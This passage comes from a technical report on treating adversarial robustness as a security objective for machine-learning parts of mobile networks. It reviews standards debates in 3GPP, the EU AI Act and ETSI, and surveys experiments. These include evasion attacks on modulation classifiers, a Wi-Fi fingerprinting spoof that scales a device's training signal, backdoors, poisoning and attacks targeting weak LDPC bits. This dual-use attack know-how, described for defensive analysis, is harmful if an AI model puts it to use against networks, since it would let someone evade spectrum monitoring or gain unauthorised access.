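Even a well-measured A(e) is an average over inputs. Suppose a classifier recognises each of 11 equally common modulations 95 percent of the time. If an attack makes it misclassify every 16-QAM signal but affects nothing else, overall accuracy falls by only 8.6 points, to 86.4 percent. The classifier would still meet a requirement that accuracy stay at or above 80 percent and drop by no more than 10 points. If 16-QAM made up 1 percent of the signals, the drop would be less than 1 point.

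This matters because attackers often want one particular mistake. Xiong and colleagues distinguish error-specific attacks, which aim for a chosen wrong class, from error-generic attacks, which aim for any wrong class. Someone who runs an illegal 16-QAM transmitter needs only that signal to pass as something else. The remedy is to measure accuracy under attack for each class k,

A_k(e) = P(f(x + δ) = y for every δ within budget e, given y = k),

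and to apply the floor to the lowest of them. For especially harmful confusions, such as radar mistaken for background noise, the operator can set a limit on that one error. Testing rare classes takes effort, since a random sample of 1,000 signals would contain only about ten from a class that makes up 1 percent.

A small error can also have a large effect without lowering measured accuracy. Suppose the network sends more phones to cell B whenever the cell's forecast load is below 80 percent. An attacker lowers the forecast from the true value of 82 percent to 78. The forecast still counts as correct because it is within 5 points of the truth, but the network now sends 300 more phones to a cell that has no room for them. In a nearly empty cell, a 15-point error would count as a failure but would not change where the network sends phones.

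The same problem arises when a model divides transmit power among users. Wang and colleagues describe attacks on such models in which a small perturbation of the input often leads to a solution the network can't carry out. For example, the allocations might add up to more power than the base station has, even if each user's figure is within a few percent of the right one.

An operator can deal with this by applying the definition to the decision instead of the forecast. For the steering model, "correct" would then mean that the network made the same choice it would have made with the true load. If some wrong choices can do much more harm than others, the operator can measure the harm directly, for instance as the minutes of overload that an attacker with 20 phones can cause.

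## Why robustness is counted as a security objective

An operator that already has objectives for confidentiality, privacy, integrity, availability, authentication, authorisation, non-repudiation and safety needs a reason to add another. The case for robustness rests on four premises:

1. The network acts on the model's output.
2. An attacker can make that output wrong using only a transmitter, while every message is authentic, every stored file is unchanged and nobody learns a secret.
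3. If an attacker can deliberately destroy a property, and this harms the network, the property needs a security objective.
4. No classical objective, read narrowly, forbids such an attack.

### How far the premises hold

Whether the network acts on an output depends on the component. The radar sensor in the shared US band determines whether a base station transmits, so its errors have immediate effects. Errors in a model that fills in a chart for a monthly report may have none. If a wrong output would not change what the network does, ordinary accuracy is enough.

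The words "using only a transmitter" matter because another objective might stop an attack that required more than that. For example, if attackers always had to steal a model's parameters first, enforcing confidentiality well would also protect the model's accuracy. Sadeghi and Larsson's attack used a substitute network, so it didn't require stealing the parameters, although they only simulated it. The wording doesn't fit the steering model, because an attacker needs subscribed phones to send it false measurements. "Using only access that the network does not refuse" would be better, since it covers both the phones and the second transmitter.

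The third premise shows that accuracy under attack has to come under some objective, but not that it needs its own. A cable is easy to cut with a digger, for example, but cables have no separate objective because availability already covers them. The case for a separate objective depends on the claim that the classical objectives leave a gap.

An attack can make a spectrum monitor fail even when all eight objectives hold on a narrow reading. Suppose the owner of an illegal transmitter adds a perturbation to the signal, and the monitor fails at its only job by labelling the signal as a permitted type. The owner learns nothing secret. The monitor's samples are exactly what arrived at its antenna, its model file is intact, and it answers on time. Nobody has impersonated anyone, given the monitor a forbidden command, denied having taken an action or been hurt.

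Other attacks do break a classical objective. A false radar report that makes a base station's users lose service violates availability under any definition, so the fourth premise is true of only some attacks.

Robustness is still useful in the radar case because it separates the supplier's responsibility from the operator's. The firm that trained the sensor can promise a level of accuracy under a specified attack, but not that users will keep their service, which also depends on how many spare channels the operator has. Robustness, like authentication, limits the attacker's means, and engineers can test either one on a single component before connecting it to anything.

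### Integrity of the output under another name

Under a broad definition of integrity, the spectrum monitor's wrong label was an integrity failure. Berghoff and colleagues, who wrote for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, take roughly this view. Their example of an attack on integrity is one that makes an AI system produce specific wrong outputs, and they treat robustness as a related aspect, alongside interpretability and documentation. Under this definition, the fourth premise is false. The disagreement is about what "integrity" means, so no experiment can settle it.

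One entry in a specification can't serve both purposes well, because correct outputs need a different number, attack budget and test.

The integrity row in the steering model's table set a limit of one unnoticed change per billion altered load reports. A classifier that mislabels 5 percent of signals when nobody is attacking has an error rate 50 million times that limit. If the operator raised the limit to 20 percent to accommodate the classifier, one in five of an attacker's altered load reports could go unnoticed.

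A robustness requirement for a classifier also has to limit the size of the change, because a strong enough perturbation will defeat any classifier, whereas a signature exposes a single altered bit as reliably as a whole new file. An engineer can check a stored file against its signature at any time, but an operator has no correct label to check a live output against, since an operator who already knew the label would not need the classifier. Testers therefore have to measure accuracy in advance, on signals whose labels they know.

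However, separating robustness from integrity has a drawback. Under ITU's definition of integrity, users are expected to find out when data is corrupt, while accuracy under attack measures only how often the output is right. An operator that moves outputs from integrity to robustness could accidentally drop the duty to notice errors, so it should write a separate requirement for detecting them.

Poisoning can also fall between the integrity and robustness entries. An intruder who edits stored training data breaches integrity, and the damage appears later as a loss of accuracy. The team that guards the files may consider the model another team's responsibility, and the team that tests the model may assume that its training data was sound. Auditors who work from the traditional trio of confidentiality, integrity and availability might skip robustness. Stating in the integrity entry that it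 covers files and messages, while robustness covers outputs, would prevent some of these oversights.

### Product quality, and 3GPP's dispute over scope

Another objection is that robustness is a matter of product quality rather than security. On this view, a classifier that fails easily is a poor classifier, and buyers can test it as they would test battery life. Berghoff and colleagues' own planning checklist partly supports this, since it lists robustness with accuracy, running time and computing resources as part of a system's required performance.

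3GPP's security group has been debating a version of this question since it began to plan its 6G work. In *Protecting every carriage of the 6G train*, a Nokia blog post about the group's August 2025 meeting, two of the company's standards specialists write that nobody disputes the importance of AI security, but that there is debate over what to standardise and what to leave to each implementation. They add that a single global standard has to accommodate three divergent approaches to AI regulation, in the United States, China and the EU.

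Later that year Huawei, HiSilicon and Lenovo proposed an AI security area for the 6G study, in *Adding Security area for AI/ML security* (2025). A note in the proposal put "the design and security of AI/ML algorithms" outside 3GPP's scope because they are specific to each implementation. The companies added the note after they were asked at the October meeting whether the study would look into the "black box" of the model. They answered that it would not, and limited the scope to interoperability.

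The proposal did cover authentication and authorisation for AI-capable parts of the network, the security of the 6G AI architecture, and the training and inference services that the core network would offer to applications. It also covered threats to the use of AI in 6G. This fits poorly with the note, because an evasion attack is such a threat and works by exploiting a weakness in the algorithm.

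In February 2026, 14 organisations, including Nokia, Ericsson, Huawei and Lenovo, backed *SA#NEW- AI Security* (2026), a shorter text without the note. The new area would have covered the security and privacy of any AI mechanisms that 3GPP's architecture and application studies later defined. At most, this left room for robustness, since the text sets no requirement for how a model should perform under attack.

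The security group did not approve it. 3GPP's *Tdoc List* (2026), its record of the meeting's decisions, shows that the group merged five rival proposals into this one and then "noted" the result, meaning it acknowledged the document without adopting it. The list does not include a reason. A proposed area on data frameworks was also noted, while one on collecting data for security monitoring was approved. The draft study that 3GPP produced that month therefore has seven security areas, the seventh being monitoring, and none for AI.

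Organisations at the meeting also disagreed on whether the study should have an attacker model. Ten, including Nokia, Huawei and Samsung, supported deleting the annex meant to contain it, while nine, including Ericsson, Vodafone and NTT DOCOMO, wanted to keep it. The group postponed the decision until Ericsson could supply an example. If the group deletes the annex, anyone who proposes a robustness requirement for 6G will have to write their own attacker model.

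Uncertainty about the architecture may explain some of the hesitation, because it is hard to write security requirements for a part of the network whose location nobody has agreed on. According to ABI Research's *3GPP Formalizes Two Competing Architectural Directions for AI in the 6G Core*, the architecture group was still advancing two rival approaches in May 2026. In one, agent-based functions added to the core would receive requests from users or applications and call existing network functions as tools. July slides from the operators' association GSMA (2026) list three competing positions on where AI should be located.

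In April 2026, Ericsson's *Designing 6G security* still predicted that the security group would define security standards for AI systems. That is one company's expectation, and it is unclear whether the group has opened an AI area since.

None of this shows that robustness is only a quality issue. The late-2025 note put the security of algorithms outside 3GPP's scope, which concerns who should write the requirement. 3GPP exists largely to make different vendors' equipment work together, and a classifier inside one receiver doesn't have to match the ones in other vendors' receivers. An operator could accept the note and still put a robustness objective in its purchase contract.

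Robustness is a security matter because difficult inputs can come from an attacker as well as from ordinary conditions. A quality test covers conditions that occur naturally, such as rain, echoes or a busy evening, and can weight each by how common it is. An attacker looks for an input that makes the system fail and sends it repeatedly, even if it is rare in normal use.

A standard can also set a requirement for a model without specifying its design. 3GPP's radio specification for base stations, TS 38.104, requires a receiver to keep at least 95 percent of its maximum throughput in a reference test while another transmitter interferes at a set power. The vendor decides how the receiver achieves this. This is very close to a robustness requirement, since it sets a minimum performance, an interference level and a test, but the interfering signal is fixed in advance. If a standard tested classifiers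 against one published perturbation, suppliers could train their models to resist that perturbation and little else. A useful test would have to let the tester design new attacks for each model.

3GPP could also include such a test in its security assurance specifications, which set out test cases for network products. Robustness does affect interoperability in one situation, when the 5G core passes a model from one vendor's function to another's. The recipient then has to rely on a model it didn't train. A standard way to report the model's accuracy under attack and the attack budget used would help the recipient decide whether to accept it.

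### Security as a matter of degree

Some engineers will object that security is either intact or broken, since an attacker either has the key or does not, whereas accuracy can be 95 percent or 80 percent. To them, a requirement that allows one wrong answer in five seems to allow attacks to succeed.

But cryptographers also define security with numbers. A typical definition calls a scheme (t, ε)-secure if

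P(the attacker succeeds) ≤ ε for every attacker who computes for at most time t.

In 5G, a control message carries a 32-bit code that shows whether anyone has altered it. Someone without the secret key has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of guessing the code in one attempt, and about a one in 4.3 million chance in a thousand attempts. Engineers don't consider the code broken merely because a guess could succeed.

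A robustness requirement has the same structure as a cryptographic one. The attack budget replaces computing time, and the share of inputs that an attacker may cause the model to get wrong replaces ε, the limit on the attacker's chance of success. Availability, one of the three traditional goals of security, is also a matter of degree: a service that is available 99.99 percent of the time is down for about 53 minutes a year. Robustness can therefore be a security objective even though it is a matter of degree.

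The objection is much stronger when it concerns the size of the numbers. Suppose a classifier just meets a floor of 80 percent accuracy under attack, and an attacker perturbs ten independent signals. The chance that the classifier mislabels at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. By comparison, the chance that one of ten guesses at the 32-bit code is correct is about 1 in 430 million. An 80 percent floor is therefore useful where the network can tolerate individual errors, as when a monitor combines many readings of the same transmitter, but nearly worthless where the attacker needs only one error.

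Cryptographers can also increase the security margin by lengthening the code. Each extra bit halves a guesser's chance of success, so going from 32 bits to 64 makes guessing about four billion times harder and adds only four bytes to each message. Engineers have no comparable method for classifiers. They can train for greater robustness, but the improvements are modest and usually reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

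The evidence for robustness figures also differs from the evidence for cryptographic ones. The security of a good cryptographic scheme rests on a mathematical problem or a design that specialists have tried to break for years. For most classifiers, the evidence is that a particular set of attacks failed. Berghoff and colleagues concluded in 2020 that attackers who adapt to a defence might get round any single AI-specific defence published by then, and recommended combining several measures. A robustness figure is therefore a legitimate security claim but weaker than a cryptographic one, and an operator shouldn't let one wrong label trigger an irreversible action.

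### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, so automatic braking in a vehicle whose commands are out of date would count as a robustness measure.

Attacks come under cybersecurity instead. The article calls for systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs or performance, including by tampering with pre-trained components. EU law therefore treats accuracy under attack as a cybersecurity property. This supports counting it as a security objective, although lawmakers' choice of headings does not prove that it is one.

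The meaning of "unauthorised third parties" could be disputed, because the owner of 20 subscribed phones is an authorised user of the network and sends measurements through the proper channel. The term can sensibly be read to include the owner, since nobody authorised them to manipulate the steering model, but a contract could remove the doubt by explicitly including subscribers.

The Act sets no minimum figure, but Article 13 requires the supplier's instructions to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the supplier tested the system against and that users can expect. A buyer of a high-risk system would therefore have a legal basis for asking about tests against attackers. Tests with random noise alone would provide little of this information.

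These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and most learned components in a network probably are not high-risk. Under the 2024 text, an AI system can be high-risk in two main ways. It can be intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which includes public communications networks. It can also be a safety component of certain regulated products, including radio equipment, when the product must be assessed by an outside body.

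Both routes depend on the term "safety component". The Act defines it as a component that performs a safety function, or one whose failure endangers health, safety or property. For critical infrastructure, an explanatory recital describes safety components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres.

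The steering model fits the recital badly because its purpose is to use capacity efficiently. Under the broader definition, a lawyer could argue that the model's failure endangers people when it sends their emergency calls to a full cell. The outcome might depend on the supplier's stated purpose for the model, since the Act classifies systems by their intended purpose. A model sold to keep emergency calls connected would be a much stronger candidate.

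The recital also excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. An anomaly detector that only looks for hijacked phones would therefore normally fall outside the critical-infrastructure route, even though attackers have an obvious reason to fool it. An operator can't use the legal category to decide which models need a robustness objective.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties for systems in listed areas such as critical infrastructure moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. An operator that signs a five-year contract now should still expect the duties to begin during its term.

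### ETSI's baseline requirements

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard that covers AI systems in general, not just high-risk ones. It excludes only systems that academics build for research and never deploy. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards.

ETSI treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity. One of its provisions requires developers and operators to design and build AI systems that withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. This provision combines requirements that the AI Act divides between robustness and cybersecurity. ETSI's definition of an adversarial attack clearly covers the second transmitter's perturbation.

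Other provisions deal with checking:

- Developers have to put every model they release through a security assessment, and operators have to test systems before deployment.
- Both should use independent testers with relevant skills.
- Developers should treat a major update as a new version and test it again.
- Both should monitor performance over time for sudden or gradual changes that could affect security.

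The provision on attacks sets no attack budget or minimum accuracy, so it leaves "withstand" largely undefined. ETSI can't mean that systems must withstand every attack, because it acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. It also lets operators weigh the cost of controls against their tolerance for risk. A separate ETSI document covers conformance assessment. ETSI cites the AI Act only as background, so a supplier shouldn't present conformance with the standard as proof of compliance with Article 15.

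An operator can still use the provision by adding the missing details. For the modulation classifier, it might write: "The supplier shall show that the classifier withstands adversarial attacks, meaning that accuracy stays at or above 80 percent for each modulation when an attacker who knows the model adds a perturbation of up to −20 dB relative to the signal at the receiver." The figures are illustrative, and whether any classifier can meet them depends on how effective attacks are in practice.

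## What attacks do to accuracy in experiments

In *Wild Networks*, Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues (2022) trained a much-studied neural network for classifying modulations on the digital modulations in a standard public data set. Even without an attack, it was right only 72 percent of the time, so it would have failed to meet a floor of 80 percent accuracy.

Researchers have attacked such networks since at least 2018. Some, such as Sadeghi and Larsson, added the perturbation directly to the receiver's input. Others, such as Kim and colleagues in 2020, sent it through a radio channel. Apruzzese and colleagues later compared published attacks of both kinds on signals 10 dB above the noise. Attackers with full knowledge and unrestricted control of the input reduced accuracy severely. Attackers who were limited by the channel and didn't know the model reduced it far less, but they did more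 damage after listening to the victim's transmissions.

Newer experiments use more modulations and stronger attacks, but their attack budgets are not always in decibels. Liu and colleagues test their 24-modulation classifier with AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks. When they retrain the classifier on perturbed signals, they limit the change to each number in the signal to 0.16 and set no limit on total power. If the signal's average power is 1 and every in-phase and quadrature number changes by 0.16, the perturbation has a power of 2 × 0.16² = 0.051, or about −13 dB. A supplier's quoted limit of 0.16 is therefore usable as an attack budget only if the supplier also gives the scale of the signal.

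In *A look at adversarial attacks on radio waveforms from discrete latent space* (2025), accuracy fell at different rates for different modulations as the attack grew stronger. 2FSK, which sends bits by switching between two frequencies, was very robust, probably because its amplitude stays constant. A classifier tested mainly on such signals would look more robust than it is.

Better reception can make a backdoor attack more successful. *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (2026) tested a backdoor on classifiers for 11 modulations. With the signal 16 dB above the noise, the attack succeeded about 80 percent of the time against a convolutional network. The success rate rose as reception improved, presumably because noise distorted the trigger less.

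### Recognising people from Wi-Fi signals

In *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025) attacked five types of model that use Wi-Fi channel measurements to identify people or what they are doing. They used recordings from laboratories and everyday settings.

Without an attack, most of the models scored at least 92 percent in the laboratory on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false detections. In everyday settings, their F1 scores ranged from 76.5 to 94.6 percent for activities and were close to 100 percent for identities.

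The table shows how often attackers with full knowledge succeeded. The figures are averages over the five models, and over attacks with and without limits meant to make them physically plausible.

| Perturbation-to-signal ratio | Activity, laboratory (%) | Activity, everyday (%) | Identity, laboratory (%) | Identity, everyday (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 dB | 3.0 | 13.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| −20 dB | 34.5 | 47.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
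| −10 dB | 58.9 | 59.2 | 11.4 | 1.4 |
| −5 dB | 64.8 | 69.4 | 17.6 | 13.4 |

An attack success rate is not the same as a loss of accuracy. If the rate s counts only inputs that the model got right beforehand, then

A(e) = A(0) × (1 − s).

If a model has 95 percent clean accuracy, an attack with a 60 percent success rate reduces its accuracy to 38 percent when the rate is measured only on inputs the model classified correctly before the attack. If the rate counts every input that ends up wrong, accuracy drops to 40 percent. This two-point difference grows as clean accuracy falls.

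The results also varied widely around the averages. For activities in everyday settings at −20 dB, the standard deviation was 46 percentage points, almost as large as the mean. Some combinations of model and attack must therefore have favored the attacker far more than others, so a buyer can't infer much about one product from the average.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes describe identity recognition as inherently resistant to attack, but they tested it with a harder attack. An attack on an activity model succeeded if it caused any wrong answer, while an attack on an identity model had to make the model name a particular wrong person. The results therefore don't show whether the resistance came from the model or from the difficulty of the attack.

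The most robust model on average had the simplest structure, a basic network without special layers for time or space. It also had the most parameters, up to 96 million. A transformer had the best clean score for laboratory activities but was among the most vulnerable models on that task. Neither a model's size nor its clean accuracy is therefore a good guide to its robustness.

An attacker who edits numbers in a file can change each one independently, but real interference affects neighbouring frequencies, successive moments and nearby antennas in related ways. When Gopalakrishnan and Hailes forced their perturbations to follow these patterns, the attacks' average success rate against activity models fell from 53.5 to 27.1 percent in the laboratory and from 75.4 to 19.3 percent in everyday settings.

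Not knowing the target model reduced the attacker's success even more. Perturbations designed on one model and used against another succeeded only 14.5 percent of the time in the laboratory and 22.1 percent in everyday settings, even at −5 dB. Part of this drop may have occurred because the researchers gave these attacks 30 steps of calculation instead of 100. Reusing one perturbation for every input reduced success less. At −10 dB, such perturbations still succeeded about 45 percent of the time against activity models, compared with 59 percent for perturbations tailored to each input.

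The low success rate of attacks transferred between models may not apply to wireless foundation models, the large shared models that Khan and colleagues survey. Two products adapted from the same foundation model would have much more in common than two models trained separately, so a perturbation designed on a public version of that model might work well against both. Operators who buy such a model should include this attack in their tests.

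### The Wi-Fi result at −18 dB

Wi-Fi fingerprinting locates a device by comparing its channel measurements with recordings from known places. In their 2023 survey, Wang and colleagues report that attacks on it can succeed more than 90 percent of the time with a perturbation at about −18 dB, or 1.6 percent of the signal's power. The figure almost certainly comes from *Over-The-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Wi-Fi Fingerprinting* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), which gives the same numbers. That paper's experiments support the figure, but its meaning is narrower than the survey suggests.

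The attacker here is the device that the access point is trying to locate. A Wi-Fi packet includes a training signal that the access point knows in advance. The access point divides what it receives by what it expected, which gives an estimate of the channel at each frequency. The attacking device multiplies its training signal at frequency k by a weight γ_k between 0.85 and 1.15. If s_k is the expected signal and h_k is the true channel, the estimate becomes

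(h_k × γ_k × s_k) / s_k = γ_k × h_k.

The device applies the same weights to the rest of the packet, so the access point still decodes its messages correctly but gets its location wrong. An attacker outside a building could use this to pass as a device inside and get network access.

Xiao and colleagues calculate the −18 dB from the amplitudes of the channel estimates with and without the weights, and it corresponds to a typical amplitude change of about 13 percent. Changing every weight by the maximum of 15 percent would give −16.5 dB, so the low ratio follows largely from the limit they chose. Because the ratio measures how much the attacker distorts its own full-strength signal, it can't be used to estimate how powerful a second transmitter would have to be to disturb another device's signal.

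The researchers tested a fully connected network and a convolutional one. They first applied the weights to recorded measurements and then transmitted weighted signals over the air.

| | Recorded data, meeting room | Over the air, corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate moves far from the true place (%) | 94.4 and 92.4 | Above 99 for both |
| Estimate moves to a place the attacker chose (%) | 74.1 and 71.8 | 65.7 and 77.5 |
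| Average ratio | −18.9 to −19.6 dB | Below −17.5 dB |

The 90 percent success rate in the survey therefore applies to attackers who are content to appear in any wrong place. Those who want to appear in a particular place succeed about 70 percent of the time. In the meeting room, the attack that aimed for any wrong place raised the median error from about 0.6 metres to between 3.3 and 3.5 metres, which is enough to put someone on the wrong side of a wall but not in another building.

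These attackers also knew the model's structure and parameters. The attack was less effective when the researchers calculated the weights on one model and used them against the other, but it still did at least about as well as random weights that could vary three times as much. Hiding the model would therefore reduce the risk but not remove it.

### From a file to the air

Most experiments so far add the perturbation directly to a file of measurements. An attacker who has to transmit it faces several obstacles, and the worst is usually the channel.

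An attacker may design a perturbation to push the received signal in one direction but misjudge how much the channel will rotate the perturbation's phase. If the error is 60 degrees, only half the amplitude pushes in the intended direction, so the attacker needs four times the power (6 dB more) for the same push. At 90 degrees, none of it does, and beyond that the perturbation pushes the opposite way. At 5 GHz, the wavelength is 6 centimetres, so changing the path length by one centimetre rotates the phase by 60 degrees. Even an attacker who measured the channel perfectly could lose most of the benefit after moving slightly.

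Timing the perturbation is also difficult. A receiver that takes 20 million samples a second takes one every 50 billionths of a second, and a radio wave travels 15 metres in that time. If the attacker is 15 metres further away than expected, each part of the perturbation lands one sample late. Attackers can design perturbations that tolerate such shifts, as Sadeghi and Larsson did, but they then can't tailor each one as closely to the signal.

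Xiao and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty. Their attacker doesn't need to synchronise with anyone, because the perturbation is part of its own transmission. It can't see the access point's channel measurements, so it measures the channel in the other direction, using the access point's regular broadcasts. The two directions are similar because the signals follow the same paths. The attacker copes with noise by choosing weights that work on all the measurements it has collected at a spot.

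The attack did about as well over the air as on recorded data, but the two tests used different rooms, radio bands, equipment and distances between measuring points. The rise from about 93 percent on recorded data to above 99 percent over the air therefore doesn't mean transmission helped the attacker. A fairer test would use the same radios, connected first by cable and then through antennas. The cable would keep the hardware's flaws but remove reflections and movement, so engineers could tell whether the hardware or the reflections and movement weakened the attack.

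Whether attackers change their own signal or someone else's seems to matter a great deal. Albousayri and Hamdaoui's forged radio fingerprints and the Wi-Fi attack both worked nearly as well over the air as in a file, and in both cases the attacker sent the whole signal. Kim and colleagues found that adding a perturbation to someone else's signal is harder, because the two signals have to combine correctly at the receiver. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that tests on files greatly overstate the danger of attacks over the air. Their evidence is for perturbations with simulated physical limits, and the conclusion probably holds better for an attacker with a second transmitter than for a dishonest device that sends the whole signal itself.

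### An attacker who can only guess

Most of the attackers above knew the model or could build a similar one. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a "myopic" attacker, who has much less information. This attacker owns ordinary subscribed devices and has a rough idea of which measurements the network's model uses, perhaps from published papers. The attacker can't see the model, its training data or its predictions, and so can only change how the devices behave without knowing whether this will work.

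The researchers rebuilt six proposed 5G functions using public data and attacked each of them.

| Task | Clean accuracy | What the attacker changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating active from background traffic, to assign slices | 99 percent | Extra packets and junk data from 6 devices | Large errors for 3 of the devices, small ones for the others |
| Predicting channel quality from other measurements | 95 percent | Reported signal strength, or the amount of traffic | Significant loss from false signal strength; none from changing only packets or only bytes |
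| Predicting channel quality from past reports | Not a percentage | One false report a minute | Errors build up over time |
| Recognising modulation | 82 percent (random forest), 72 percent (neural network) | Between 25 and 100 of 256 signal measurements | Both fail under strong changes, the neural network sooner |
| Dividing transmit power among 20 phones | Not a percentage | The reported location of one phone | Other phones in the cell lose 3 to 20 percent of their spectral efficiency |
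| Assigning slices from the network's own indicators | 100 percent | The hour and day of use | No effect |

Spectral efficiency is the amount of data a link carries for a given bandwidth. A random forest is an older type of model that combines the votes of many decision trees.

In the third case, the model predicts the next value from the last 30 reports, which arrive once a second. Each false report stays in its input for 30 predictions, so one false report a minute affects half of all predictions, although fewer than 2 percent of the reports are false. False reports of the lowest possible quality did much more harm than those close to the true value, but were also easier for an operator to spot.

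In the power-allocation case, the model gave a suitable answer for the locations it received, but one of them was false, so the answer was wrong for the real network. A test that scored the model against the altered locations would not detect the error. Earlier researchers reduced spectral efficiency by up to 20 percent, but to do so they moved all 20 phones in their simulation and needed access to the model's outputs. Apruzzese and colleagues' attacker caused a similar loss for one of the other phones by lying about a single location.

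The attacker in the traffic-separation case could also poison the model when the operator retrained it. Performance began to degrade across the whole network once at least half of the traffic records from the attacker's six devices were altered. Even when almost all of those devices' records were altered, they made up no more than about 5 percent of the training data.

The last case is the most useful for designers. The model relied mainly on indicators that only the operator could set, such as the permitted packet delay, so an outsider could change almost nothing. The protection came from the choice of inputs rather than the model itself. An insider with access to those indicators could still attack the model.

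The researchers tested prototypes, and only one model for most tasks. Real operators may check reports in ways the prototypes didn't. Even so, the power-allocation case and the channel-quality case resemble that of the traffic-steering model, since all three depend on what subscribers' phones report. The first two suggest that an attacker model for such a component shouldn't assume the attacker needs inside knowledge.

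### A learned link that took more power to break

In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, an attacker needed up to 14 times as much power to cause the same distortion on the learned link as on the conventional one for pictures, and 16 times as much for channel reports. They support this result with a mathematical argument and with separate attacks for each kind of link.

The argument starts from the bound on a smooth decoder, in which G is the most that the decoder can magnify a change in its input. Noise is also a change in the input. If a message takes N transmitted values and each picks up noise of power σ², the noise alone causes a distortion of at most N σ² G². Putting this into the earlier bound gives

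ρ* ≥ (√L* / G − √(N σ²))²,

where ρ* is the least attack power and L* is the distortion that the operator wants to prevent. Suppose L* is 16 and the total noise power N σ² is 1. If G is 2, the attacker needs a power of at least 1. If G is 1, the attacker needs at least 9.

Training on noisy signals tends to keep G small. Noise pushes the signal in every direction, so a decoder that strongly magnified changes in any direction would make large errors in training.

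The formula holds only when √L*/G is larger than √(N σ²), because otherwise noise alone might cause the distortion. It also treats the decoder as perfect when there is no noise, but the links in the experiments send a quarter as many values as the source contains, so some detail is lost even on a perfect channel and the real guarantee is weaker. The experiments report no value of G for the trained decoders, so smoothness is a plausible but unmeasured explanation for the result.

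For the conventional link, Zhang and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the least power an attack needs. An attacker can always use random noise, so the least power can't be more than noise would need. They calculated that amount from Shannon's limit on how much information a noisy channel can carry. They argued that the learned link is more robust whenever its lower bound is above the conventional link's upper bound.

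This step doesn't work as a proof. Shannon's limit applies to any link with the same bandwidth and power, including a learned one, so a correct lower bound for the learned link can't exceed the limit for the conventional link. The smoothness bound is still useful as a guarantee for a learned decoder, but the claim that learned links are stronger has to be supported by the experiments.

### The two attacks and what they measured

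The conventional link compresses the source and protects it with a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code, an error-correcting code that 5G also uses. Each bit takes part in several checks, and the decoder passes information between bits and checks until they agree. Some bits are weak points, either because an error in them can spread to many others or because they belong to short loops in which the decoder keeps repeating its own mistakes.

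The attacker identifies the weak bits in advance from the code's structure. After seeing the received signal, the attacker pushes each symbol towards the point where the receiver is least sure of its bits, giving the weak bits ten times the usual weight. The attacker recalculates after every small step and stops when decoding fails. With the signal 12 dB above the noise, this attack needed about a third of the power of one based on reinforcement learning against the same code.

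The learned link is easier to analyse because its decoder is a smooth function. The attacker calculates which small change to the received signal would increase the distortion fastest, makes that change, and repeats until the distortion reaches the target. This attack also took less power than an established one that the researchers adapted for comparison.

| | Pictures | Channel reports |
|---|---|---|
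| Source | Small colour photographs | Simulated measurements from a 32-antenna base station |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 12 dB | 10 dB |
| Distortion that counts as success | Peak signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB, a very poor picture | Error with 2.5 percent of the original's power |
| Power needed, conventional link | 0.0075 | 0.031 |
| Power needed, learned link | 0.11 | 0.5 |

Both attackers know the whole system and see the received signal, including its noise, before they choose a perturbation. Nobody could do this over the air, because the signal would already have arrived by then. The attacker on the learned link also uses the original picture to calculate the error. This extra knowledge should help the attacker, which makes the learned link's result more convincing.

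The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Neither attack is sure to find the least power needed, so a better one could appear for either link. The attack on the LDPC code is new and so may have more room for improvement, and improving it would widen the gap. The tests also used only one basic design of learned link and a simple channel model.

The choice of distortion matters too. A learned link gets gradually worse, whereas a conventional one fails suddenly. So if an operator cared about a slight blur, an attacker might need little power to cause one on the learned link, while the conventional link showed no change. The channel reports are some evidence against this, because the gap was just as large for an error of only 2.5 percent. But each task had only one target, so these results don't show where the order might reverse.

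A conventional receiver can also detect that decoding has failed and request the message again, an advantage that distortion doesn't measure. A learned decoder of this kind always produces a picture, however bad, so the user may not realise that anything is wrong.

### Are learned systems always weaker?

The results show that a learned system is not always weaker than the conventional one it replaces. When Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack for the conventional code, the conventional link did worse. The belief that learned systems are always weaker rests on testing neural networks against attacks designed for them, but testing conventional codes only against random noise, which engineers have spent decades preparing for.

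These experiments don't show that learned systems are generally more robust. Saini and colleagues' learned 5G receivers lost far more data blocks when the perturbation took account of the decoder. That decoder was built from the steps of an LDPC decoder, so the learned receivers may have kept some of the code's weak points. In Apruzzese and colleagues' modulation test, the random forest was more accurate than the neural network both with and without an attack, although the attacker was only guessing.

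The smoothness argument also doesn't apply directly to a modulation classifier. A decoder that reconstructs a picture can respond to a small change in its input with a small error, but a classifier has to choose one label, so somewhere between QPSK and 16-QAM a tiny change must switch the label. Training can move that boundary away from common signals but can't remove it. An operator who replaces a conventional link with a learned one might therefore gain robustness there while their spectrum monitor remains easy to fool.

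## Testing, meeting and paying for a robustness requirement

An operator that wants a modulation classifier for its spectrum monitor could expand the earlier illustrative requirement into a full version like this.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Task | Choose among eight digital modulations from 128 pairs of samples |
| Attacker | Knows the model, its parameters and every defence, and can compute a new perturbation for each signal |
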